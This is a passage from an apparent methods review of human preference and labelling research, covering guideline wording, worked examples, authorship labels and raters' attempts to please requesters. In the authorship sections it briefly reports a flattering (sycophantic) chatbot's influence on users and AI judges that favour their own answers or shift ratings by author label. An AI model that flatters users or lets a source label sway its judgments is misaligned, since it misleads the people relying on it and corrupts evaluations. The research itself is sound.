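To check reliability, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgments of each set in half at random and calculated scores from each half. The scores from the two halves correlated at 0.88 on average. That is high, but not comparable with Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappas, because each Ruddit score averages many judgments, which removes much of the noise. Like agreement between raters, the correlation can't reveal a bias in the wording.

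Comparisons have a practical advantage for offensive text. After reading many vicious comments, a worker may stop finding milder ones offensive but can still tell which of two is worse. However, a comment's score then depends partly on the comments shown with it, and a moderator would still have to decide what score makes a comment unacceptable.

Best–worst scaling also doesn't remove the problem that Shafir raised. The formula treats a pick as least offensive as the exact opposite of a pick as most offensive. Workers might pick a comment that warmly defends one person while insulting another 12 times as most offensive and 12 times as least offensive. It would then score 0, the same as a bland comment that nobody picked. But the method records both kinds of pick, and Hada and colleagues published the individual annotations, so researchers could look for comments that workers often picked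 both ways. They couldn't do this with a dataset that records only which response was better.

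## Definitions, rules and examples in the guideline

A rating question is usually one sentence long, so the guideline has to define the question's terms. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, discuss the question "Is there a dog in this image?" The image might show a wolf, a wax model of a dog, or only part of a dog. The right answer depends on why someone is asking. A developer of self-driving cars may care only about animals the car must avoid, while an online shop may want to include toy dogs.

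A blurry photo of a husky is difficult to label, but an expert might still identify the animal. A clear photo of a wolf is ambiguous if the guideline doesn't mention wolves, because even an expert can't tell which answer the requester wants. A guideline can deal with such borderline items in several ways:

| Type of instruction | Example | What the rater still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "A dog is a domesticated canine" | Whether a wax model or a visible tail is enough |
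| Rule | "Answer yes if any part of a live, domesticated dog is visible" | Little, unless the animal is hard to identify |
| Standard | "Answer yes if the image shows a dog that a driver should avoid" | What a driver should avoid |
| Worked example | A photo of a wolf, marked "no" | Which feature of the photo made the answer "no" |

A rule bases the answer on facts the rater can check, but it only covers cases its author foresaw. A standard also covers cases nobody foresaw, although raters may disagree about them. An example settles one case, and the rater has to work out which other cases resemble it.

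Definitions of hate speech often leave many questions open. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five things to decide when writing a definition: which groups count as targets, whether dominant groups are among them, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference counts, and what consequences the text might have. Under these criteria, "They should lock you up!" is threatening but isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. It becomes hate speech if the speaker adds a slur against that group. The researchers argue that a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases but not remove it, since even courts struggle to apply hate speech laws consistently.

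### Personal opinions, detailed rules and a short definition

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of guideline. A *descriptive* guideline asks for the rater's own view and treats differences between raters as information. A *prescriptive* guideline asks the rater to apply one stated view, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the guideline has a gap. They argue that many datasets do neither clearly, which leaves users unable to interpret the disagreement in them. (A later section covers when a rule should replace personal judgment.)

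To illustrate the difference, they recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, in the same order.

| Group | Question | Criteria supplied | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
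| Detailed rules | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A full guideline, behind a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One sentence | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The one-sentence definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

Agreement was significantly higher with detailed rules than with the personal question (p < 0.001). With only the short definition, agreement was as low as when people gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views. This makes sense because the short definition asks raters to decide what is abusive instead of what is hateful, and people who disagree about one will often disagree about the other.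 Adding the word "criteria" to the question is therefore not enough to make raters' judgments consistent.

The agreement figures imply that the less common label made up roughly 20% of answers in the personal and short-definition groups, and 17% in the detailed-rules group. If it was the same label in all three groups, raters with detailed rules were about as strict as the others but agreed more on which posts should get that label.

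The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the detailed rules. According to the appendix, the prompt with those rules also included a request for "objective judgments" and an instruction to disregard personal feelings. The short-definition prompt contained neither. These additions seem unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on their own, but they may have contributed. The effect of the personal question is also unclear, because nobody answered it after reading the detailed rules.

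Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Raters who gave their own opinions would presumably agree more about a typical sample, so the detailed rules would have less disagreement to remove.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, also found that a definition could change answers without making people agree. They randomly assigned 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees, either with Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet or with no definition. Participants who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others (p = 0.01). They called fewer tweets hate speech, 32.6% against 40.3%, but the difference wasn't significant. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions,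 and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

Participants with the definition gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions only 3.6% of the time. Ross and colleagues suggest that these participants had adjusted their own opinions to match the definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition came from Twitter's list of prohibited conduct, so anyone who thought a tweet met the definition had good reason to say Twitter should ban it, whatever they personally thought of the policy.

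### Why agreement is not accuracy

Röttger and colleagues measured whether raters agreed with one another, not whether they applied the guideline correctly. A mistake in the guideline can raise agreement because every rater reads it, just as a slanted rating question can. For example, if a detailed guideline omits disabled people from its list of protected groups, careful raters will all mark insults against disabled people as not hateful, and kappa will rise.

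With a descriptive guideline, removing disagreement can even make the labels less accurate, because some of it reflects real differences of opinion.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, an experiment that repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. One task was to decide whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers labelled 100 texts themselves and reached an alpha of only about 0.27. They then wrote a clearer codebook (their field's term for a guideline), with explicit rules about what to include and exclude and advice on mixed cases. When they relabelled the texts, alpha rose to about 0.64. This is weak evidence about other raters, because the same three people had helped to develop the new codebook and had already labelled the texts.

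They also randomly assigned 22 crowdworkers to label the same 20 texts, 10 with the original codebook and 12 with the revised one. The chance that two labels for the same text differed fell from about 42% to 29% with the revised codebook (p = 0.005). The workers' agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.167). The clearer codebook seems to have made the workers agree more with one another, but it didn't clearly increase their agreement with the researchers who wrote it.

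The crowd experiment had only a few people in each group, and its significance tests treat the 20 texts as the sample, so they don't fully account for differences between workers. Two or three unusually careful workers could have produced part of the improvement.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested 64 versions of their instructions on language models. Adding classification rules increased the models' agreement with the human labels by about 3 percentage points, while adding a definition of the topic increased it by about 0.6 points. But two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with the researchers under the more detailed revised codebook than under the original.

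### Rules and standards for wheelchair access

Some tasks have an answer key, which lets researchers measure accuracy directly. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people label 100 photos of building entrances as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. They borrowed the distinction between rules and standards from legal theory, where a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. Participants received one of three instructions at random, which stayed on screen throughout:

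| Instruction | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | No steps, but a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm is allowed; ramps must be easy to use, safe and have a handrail | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, but a small doorstep or curb is allowed if technically necessary; ramps must be easy to use and safe | 76.8% |
| Standard | Wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help | 74.9% |

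Accuracy with the incomplete rules was only about 2 points higher than with the standard, even though the incomplete rules look much more like the full rules. Like Röttger and colleagues' short definition, they looked like a set of criteria but left out details that raters needed. The phrase "easy to use and safe" leaves raters nearly as much to decide as the standard does.

The researchers also offered a randomly chosen half of the participants a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50 in base pay, if at least 8 of 10 randomly selected answers were correct. Average accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it, a much smaller difference than the one between rules and standards. The bonus made a significant difference only for people who had the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7% (the paper's abstract gives 87.5%).

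Both the rules and the bonus slowed participants down. Participants with rules took 2.95 seconds per photo, compared with 2.56 seconds for those with the standard. Those who could earn the bonus took 3.14 seconds, compared with 2.47 for the rest. Laux and colleagues conclude that rules were a cheaper way to improve accuracy, although they did not count the cost of writing the rules.

The main weakness is the answer key, which one of the researchers created by applying the full rules. Suppose a photo shows a gentle ramp without a handrail. A participant following the standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could get in without help. That answer would count as wrong under the key because of a handrail requirement the participant had never seen. This could also explain why the bonus had no clear effect without the full rules, since extra care would not reveal the missing requirement.

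The errors fit this explanation. For entrances that the key classed as not barrier-free, accuracy was 60% with the standard and 76% with the rules. The differences were much smaller for barrier-free entrances. Laux and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that they based their rules on German building codes, that people with the rules still made errors, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. These are reasonable points, but the experiment still mainly shows that people apply a requirement better when someone tells them what it is. It doesn't show that the rules identify the entrances wheelchair users can use.

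### Longer text and pictures

The obvious remedy for an incomplete guideline is to add more text. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested this on images from keyhole surgery, in which annotators had to outline the medical instruments. They compared three guidelines:

- **Minimal text:** 168 words on seven slides, covering the most common cases.
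- **Extended text:** 446 words on ten slides, adding counterexamples and uncommon cases.
- **Extended text with pictures:** 961 words on 16 slides, with annotated images and rare cases.

The annotators were 156 professionals from four labelling companies and 708 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person used only one guideline. The researchers compared the outlines with high-quality reference outlines using the Dice score:

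Dice score = 2 × area of overlap/(area of the annotator's outline + area of the reference outline)

A score of 1 means the outlines match perfectly, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. The researchers counted a 0 as a severe error, which would include missing an instrument altogether.

| Change in guideline | Median change in severe errors | Range across the five providers | Median change in typical Dice score |
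|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal to extended text | +0.4% | −31.7% to +14.8% | No change |
| Extended text to extended text with pictures | −33.9% | −52.3% to −13.6% | +2.2% |

The extra text made no significant difference, even though professional annotators had said in a survey that comprehensive descriptions improve their work. The version with pictures reduced severe errors at all four companies and on Mechanical Turk. Compared with minimal text, it multiplied the odds of a severe error by 0.37 (95% credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). If 30% of images had a severe error with minimal text, about 14% would have one with the pictures.

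The improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures didn't significantly improve their outlines. The pictures apparently helped annotators recognise borderline cases rather than draw more carefully. An instrument in shadow, for example, may be easier to recognise from a picture than from a description.

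Still, the comparison can't show that the pictures alone were responsible. The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text and covered more rare cases. The researchers used the guidelines in the same order at every provider, at least ten days apart, instead of randomly assigning annotators to them. Using new annotators each time prevented individuals from carrying over what they had learned, but managers at the providers could have become more familiar with the task.

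The 14,040 annotated images also came from repeated labelling of only 234 different frames, all from one dataset. The labelling company understand.ai, where Rädsch had worked, provided the annotations and some of the funding.

Professional annotators' odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers, other things being equal. The pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% for professionals and 13.6% for crowdworkers. Experience may explain some of the difference between the groups, but their working conditions also differed. Each professional annotated 72 images, while each crowdworker annotated only four and so had little reason to study a 16-slide guideline. The two groups also used different software.

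### What raters copy from examples

Examples can also change labels without making them more consistent. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked crowdworkers to mark the words that mattered most for a known answer. They used 100 film reviews labelled as positive or negative and 100 common-sense questions. Three people annotated each text under each of seven instructions.

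Four of the seven instructions were vague and differed only slightly. They told annotators to mark "words" or "parts" of the text that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more used one of these wordings and added four worked examples. One set of examples marked only the most relevant words, and the other marked longer phrases. For a review that called a film's acting wonderful, the first might mark "wonderful" and the second "the acting is wonderful". The seventh instruction had no examples but gave a precise rule: mark a word if removing it would reduce your confidence in the answer.

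| Instruction | Share of words marked in reviews | Share of words marked in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording used with the examples, on its own | 32% | 30% |
| Same wording, with examples marking single words | 36% | 33% |
| Same wording, with examples marking phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Removal rule | 21% | 20% |

The phrase examples led people to mark considerably more text. On the reviews, the removal rule produced the highest agreement of any instruction, and neither set of examples increased agreement between annotators. On the questions, agreement was generally higher and the removal rule had no such advantage. Chiang and Lee suggest that people already tended to pick the same words in the questions because they were shorter and drew on common sense.

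The choice of instruction also affected which AI explanation method looked best. These methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's answer, and researchers often judge them by comparing their results with human annotations. Integrated Gradient scored higher than Gradient, a simpler method, against annotations made under the removal rule (0.47 versus 0.42), but lower against annotations made with the phrase examples (0.34 versus 0.41).

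Chiang and Lee's experiment has limitations. They don't describe assigning workers to instructions at random, and they report no significance tests for the differences. They chose workers who had done well on a trial task. They also deliberately chose texts with an obvious answer, so there were few borderline cases where examples could help.

Pradhan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to search the internet for images whose correct label was unclear under a short guideline. The requester labelled some of these images and added them to the guideline, which workers then used to label a test set. Across six image-labelling tasks, the added examples improved accuracy, and key ambiguous examples helped more than randomly chosen ones. Workers can already label an ordinary dog, so an example of one helps them less than an example of a wolf, whose label they would otherwise have to guess.

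But a single labelled photo of a wolf fits many rules. If the photo shows a wolf in the snow and the answer is "no", a worker might conclude that wolves don't count, that wild animals don't count, or that the dog has to be the main subject of the photo. A worker in a hurry might even answer "no" to any snowy photo. Adding a photo of a husky in similar snow, marked "yes", would rule out the mistake about snow. Examples are therefore most informative when they differ in the feature that matters and are otherwise alike.

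If all the examples share an irrelevant feature, which can easily happen by accident, raters can anchor on it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that an average of 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same short word pattern. A later section covers how such patterns spread into datasets that crowdworkers write.

### Examples in preference guidelines

The Euro 2024 example in the HelpSteer3 guideline shows raters that naming the right winner matters more than getting the date and city right. It makes this priority much clearer than an instruction to "consider overall correctness" would. Raters still have to decide for themselves how many wrong details would outweigh a correct main fact, and which fact is the main one in a long answer about the causes of a war.

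No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared preference guidelines with and without examples. Nakamura and colleagues' crowd experiment is one of the closest, but its participants classified texts, and its revised codebook added rules and examples together. The other experiments in this section also had people classify or mark one item at a time. A preference rater has to weigh several qualities of two responses, which may make it harder to see what an example is meant to show and easier to notice something superficial, such as length.

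Researchers could test this by writing two guidelines that teach the same rule with the same explanations but different examples. The better response would always be the longer one in the first guideline's examples and the shorter one in the second's. A third group of raters would get the rule without examples. If raters who saw the first guideline then chose longer responses more often than those who saw the second, they would have learned something about length that the designers did not intend to teach. Researchers could also include pairs where the rule gives a clear answer, to check whether either set of examples helped raters apply it correctly.

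## Telling raters which text was written by AI

A rating screen can also tell raters where a text came from, for example with the label "AI-generated" above it. If raters prefer a text by a person, they may be reacting to the label, or the person's text may be better. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing the same texts to three groups of raters, one with correct labels, one with the labels swapped, and one with no labels.

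The Bradley–Terry model from earlier shows how this works. Let q be the human text's lead, in log-odds, when raters judge only the writing. Let b be the advantage a text gains from being the one with the "human" label:

log-odds of choosing the human text, correct labels = q + b

log-odds of choosing the human text, swapped labels = q − b

The average of the two results is q, and half the difference between them is b. The unlabelled group provides a check, since its log-odds should be close to q.

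### Swapping the labels

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments this way from workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared a human text with one by ChatGPT, Claude or Llama. They judged which version of a Wikipedia introduction was more readable, which news summary gave the most relevant information clearly, or which paragraph better supported an argument. The table shows how often they chose the text that a person had really written, with b calculated from the two labelled groups:

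| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

For rephrasing, q comes out at −0.08, which predicts that 48% of unlabelled choices should go to the human text. The actual figure was 48.8%. A b of 0.69 is large: two equally good texts would split about 67 to 33 in favour of the one with the human label. (The abstract describes a preference of "over 30%", but that is a relative increase. Correct labels raised the human text's share by 15 or 16 percentage points.)

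The unlabelled group still had some beliefs about authorship, because its members had to guess which text a person had written before they chose one. They guessed at about chance for two tasks and got 57% right for the summaries. The comparison between correct and swapped labels avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues don't describe assigning workers to the conditions at random, but differences between the groups seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

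In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) randomly assigned 556 participants to see passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and from GPT-4, which wrote versions in 30 of those styles. Participants chose which passage better matched each style. Without labels, they picked the AI version 55.3% of the time. Correct labels lowered that to 47.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 61.5%.

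Here b is 0.28, less than half of what Zhu and colleagues' figures imply. The two experiments differ in their texts, questions and participants, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Some of the 0.28 may reflect respect for a famous author, since one label named Queneau and his translator while the other named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plain labels, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and found a similar effect, but only with language models as judges.

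One exercise required a passage without the letter "e", a rule anyone could check, and GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose it when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, compared with six of 33 when it was labeled as human-written. With so few people the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of the usual boost from a human label. Perhaps labels matter less when raters have something definite to check.

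The labels influenced the 13 language models that judged the same passages more than they influenced people. The models chose the AI version 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, which gives a b of 0.72. Their written explanations changed too. One model dismissed GPT-4's Cockney passage as "standard English with occasional slang", then called the same passage "more natural and less forced" when it was labeled as human-written. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges still needs to hide from them who wrote each text.

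### Favouring people or marking down AI

In both experiments, one text in each pair was labelled as human and the other as AI, so the results can't show whether the human label helped, the AI label hurt, or both. To find out, researchers can give each person a single text and include a group that sees no label. If the human label raises ratings compared with no label and the AI label leaves them unchanged, people are favouring human work rather than marking down AI work.

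Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experimental evidence of this "human favoritism". People rated advertising copy and campaign messages more highly when they knew a professional had written them unaided, but disclosing AI involvement made no significant difference to their ratings.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, tested very short stories by Claude with a human label, an AI label and no label. The 254 readers in the main analysis rated the stories from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend them. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and none of the differences was significant.

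*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. An AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary by Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. This does not necessarily conflict with Todasco and Cesare's result, because their experiment was too small to rule out a penalty of that size. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 would be 0.29 points, and their means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the AI label's effect of −0.64 to +0.24. They say themselves that they could not reliably detect small effects.

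Raj and colleagues tried to remove the penalty for text labeled as AI-written by changing a story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably helped. Their evidence on whether a gap exists is much stronger than Todasco and Cesare's. However, because Raj and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones, their results don't show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

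The labels changed how long Todasco and Cesare's readers thought the story took to write. They estimated 148 minutes with a human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes with an AI label. The 75-minute estimate suggests that many readers who saw no label assumed a human wrote the story. Readers can also assume that unlabelled text was written by AI.

 

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found that some readers in marketplace reviews suspected AI authorship even without a label, usually while complaining that a book was shallow or badly presented. Raters may therefore form a view about whether AI wrote a text even when it isn't labeled.

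Todasco and Cesare also excluded 43 of their 300 participants who did not remember who had supposedly written the story. This suits a study of how people respond to a label they have noticed. But the exclusions were uneven, at 27% in one group and 12% across the others, which weakens the random assignment. A developer deciding whether to show a label would also want to count the people who overlook it.

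### Ratings and behaviour

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether a label changes what people do as well as what they say. They gave 654 people the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, while the others were led to believe that Brown had. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Either answer could have real consequences.

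The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. However, the average payment differed by only 0.2 cents, and the work people offered and the time they spent reading barely changed. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a fall in willingness to pay of more than 0.18 standard deviations.

The label may also have changed how readers interpreted the story. It was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, and people who thought an AI had written it were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect him to use AI himself. A label can affect how someone interprets a text before they judge its quality.

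*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar split between opinions and behaviour. Its 2,610 participants used the same flattering chatbot with no banner, a banner saying that it was AI, or one of two stronger warnings. The banners changed how participants saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Preference labels are closer to the ratings in these experiments than to the payments, because raters give an opinion and don't have to live with the response they choose. Being told that a text is by AI is therefore more likely to affect them.

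Large differences in quality can still outweigh a label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) had 500 people read advice and varied its real author and stated author separately. The label had a statistically significant but small effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.04. This statistic is the share of variation linked to one factor, after setting aside variation linked to the others. For the real author, it was 0.32 on ratings of cognitive empathy, or understanding of another person's situation. Advice from a language model averaged 4.17, and advice from people averaged 3.50.

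### Naming the model or its maker

Most preference raters compare two AI responses, so labeling both "AI" wouldn't help them choose, but naming the model or company might affect their choice. Somebody who has heard that one company's models are good at coding could rate its answer more favorably, and somebody who dislikes the company could rate it less favorably. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes a possible placebo effect of such expectations, in which people may rate a model lower because they believe it is weaker, even when the underlying technology is the same.

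Few studies have measured how this affects human raters. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people had less human-like trust in the supposedly Chinese model, but they trusted its functioning just as much, and it changed their minds equally well. Each participant used only one chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how a name would affect a choice between two answers. It does suggest that a name would affect ratings of trust more than ratings of how convincing an argument was.

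Researchers have run more tests on AI judges, with mixed results. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an Anthropic judge rated texts up to 0.28 points higher on average when the filename credited a rival's model, while a Google judge rated them 0.18 points lower. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models judge answers to medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Showing the names made the judges slightly less likely to favour their own answers, although the change was statistically significant only for Claude Opus. Most of the judges' preference for their own answers must have come from the text itself, perhaps from its style or formatting, so hiding names would not remove it.

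Writing a review before giving a rating may also reduce the effect of disclosure. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with different statements about the use of AI. When a paper disclosed work by an AI research agent, Google's Argon model lowered its rating by 0.48 points if asked only for a rating, and by 0.32 points if it wrote a review first. Disclosing that AI had only helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. It would be worth testing whether human raters also rely less on a label after writing down their reasons.

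### How comparison platforms hide names

Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, hides the models' names until after the vote. A user enters a request, reads answers from two models and picks one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode where users choose which named models to compare. The site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allows companies to test unreleased models under anonymous labels.

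An anonymous model can reveal its identity by stating its name. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the original paper on the platform of that name, describes a filter that removes conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". The filter is necessary because models often give their names when asked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 private models from ten providers by asking anonymous models who they were. Another 14 remained unidentified.

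Filtering names can't hide a model's style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier identified which of five chatbots wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guesses. Its accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words in each text, so vocabulary alone must reveal a great deal. People are probably much worse at this, since Zhu and colleagues' workers often couldn't tell AI text from human text. But someone who uses the same chatbot every day sees many examples of its writing, as the classifier did, and may learn to recognize it.

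Even if only some voters recognise a model, they could affect a close ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, but a fifth of voters recognise model A and choose it 65% of the time out of loyalty. Everyone else splits evenly. Model A then wins 53% of the votes, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.12, or about 21 points on the Elo-style scale that many leaderboards use. Arena can adjust its rankings for style, but it can't tell from a vote whether someone liked the style or recognised the model.

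A better way to measure the effect would be to show the same pairs of answers to randomly assigned groups of raters, with correct model names, swapped names or no names. Comparing Arena's anonymous votes with its named ones would be less informative, because users of the named mode choose the models themselves and may already have a favourite.

### When the author matters

Whether authorship is relevant depends on what raters are judging. Zhu and colleagues asked which paragraph was more readable. Changing a paragraph's label doesn't change how readable it is, so if the label changes raters' answers, it has biased the measurement. It is less clear whether telling raters an author's likely race, as in the hate speech experiment described earlier, biases their labels, because the speaker's identity can affect what a phrase means.

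Authorship can be good evidence of a text's accuracy when readers can't check it themselves. Someone reading advice about a drug dose has reason to care whether a pharmacist or a chatbot wrote it, and who would be responsible for a mistake. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects on other judgments. Lower confidence might be sensible if AI content of that kind contains more errors on average. But a rater checking a particular answer should look for errors in it, because marking it down for its source would penalise an accurate answer too.

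Readers may also value human authorship for its own sake. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of these said it was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds cared about writers' livelihoods. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a book, even though these participants didn't offer more money for the story when they thought a person had written it. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes another reason for regulators to require disclosure, which is to protect audiences from deception.

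None of this is a good reason to show authorship to raters whose labels will train a reward model. The model's input includes the prompt and the response, but not who wrote the response. Suppose raters can see which answers are human and which are AI, and the human answers happen to be shorter. If seeing the authorship leads raters to favour the human answers, the reward model may learn to favour short ones. Zhu and colleagues raise a related concern, that RLHF could train models towards whatever people associate with human writing.

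A developer who wants to measure both quality and trust can ask about quality first. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices, made raters choose between two anonymous recordings and locked that choice before showing any detailed questions. A developer could lock a quality judgment in the same way, then reveal the author and ask how far the rater would trust the answer. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) similarly asked readers for their impressions of an author before and after telling them how much of the text AI had generated or edited. Answers given after the disclosure need some caution, because readers can easily guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds.

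## Raters who try to give the requester what they think is wanted

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to its participants. These cues include rumours about the study, how researchers recruit people, the instructions and the procedure. For example, if people take the same test before and after a treatment, they will realise that the researchers expect a change.

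Orne studied hypnosis, and his team wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless hypnotised, but they couldn't find one. They gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. People went on for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Afterwards, participants explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar.

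Each group had only three or four people, and they were obeying an explicit instruction. Demand characteristics are less direct, because participants first have to work out what the researchers hope to find. Orne thought many would try, since they wanted to be a "good subject" whose answers made the study a success. In one of his earlier studies, an effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis. That fits his account, but some of them may have noticed the effect in themselves and inferred the hypothesis from it.

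### From a hint to a changed label

A guideline can contain such cues too. Suppose it asks raters which response they personally prefer, but its introduction mentions that the company has worked hard to make its assistant less wordy. A rater who wants to please the company concludes that it hopes the shorter responses will win, and picks a short response over a longer one they liked slightly more. The label then reflects the rater's guess about the company instead of their own preference.

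The remark has no effect if any of these steps fails. Raters may skim the introduction or draw a different conclusion from it. They may not care what the company hopes for, or they may like the longer response too much to choose the shorter one. The cue can also come from elsewhere in the annotation instrument, such as an author label or worked examples in which the shorter response always wins.

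Orne's student volunteers hoped to contribute to science, but paid raters have more practical reasons to comply. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) write in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* that Mechanical Turk workers worry about losing pay if a requester doesn't approve their work, and that they need a high approval rate to qualify for later tasks. For example, if a requester admits only workers with a rate above 95%, a worker with 480 approvals from 500 tasks (96%) would no longer qualify after six rejections in a row, which would lower the rate to 94.9%.

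The requester has most of the power. It writes the instructions, judges the work and decides whether to offer more, and it usually loses little if one worker leaves. Workers are in an even weaker position when the question is subjective, because they can't point to a correct answer in a dispute. If the requester checks labels against its own staff's opinions, the safest strategy is to guess those opinions. OpenAI, for instance, selected its InstructGPT raters partly for agreeing with its researchers.

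Raters can do this without being dishonest, because they may sincerely come to see whatever the requester seems to value as a sign of a better response. Orne concluded from interviews that people weren't merely complying on purpose.

### Putting bounds on the effect

Nobody can directly observe how a rater would have answered without trying to please the requester. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead give participants explicit hints, telling one random group that the researchers expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. If the hints are strong enough, the undistorted average should lie between the two groups' averages.

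A simplified version of their model shows what this requires:

answer = undistorted answer + k × belief

The belief is −1 if a rater is sure that the requester wants a low answer, 1 if the rater is sure that it wants a high one, and 0 if the rater has no idea. The number k is how far a rater who was sure would move to please the requester. If the guideline alone produces a belief of g, and the researchers' added cue alone would produce a belief of c, the two combine as:

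belief = (g + c)/(1 + gc)

Suppose raters score a response's helpfulness from 1 to 7. The undistorted average is 4.0, k is 0.5, and hints in the guideline have produced a belief of 0.4 that the requester wants high scores. Without any added cue, the average is 4.2, which is 0.2 too high. The table shows the averages after the researchers add cues of two different strengths:

| Strength of the added cue | Average with a "low" cue | Average with a "high" cue | Does the range contain 4.0? |
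|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.87 | 4.40 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 4.11 | 4.28 | No |

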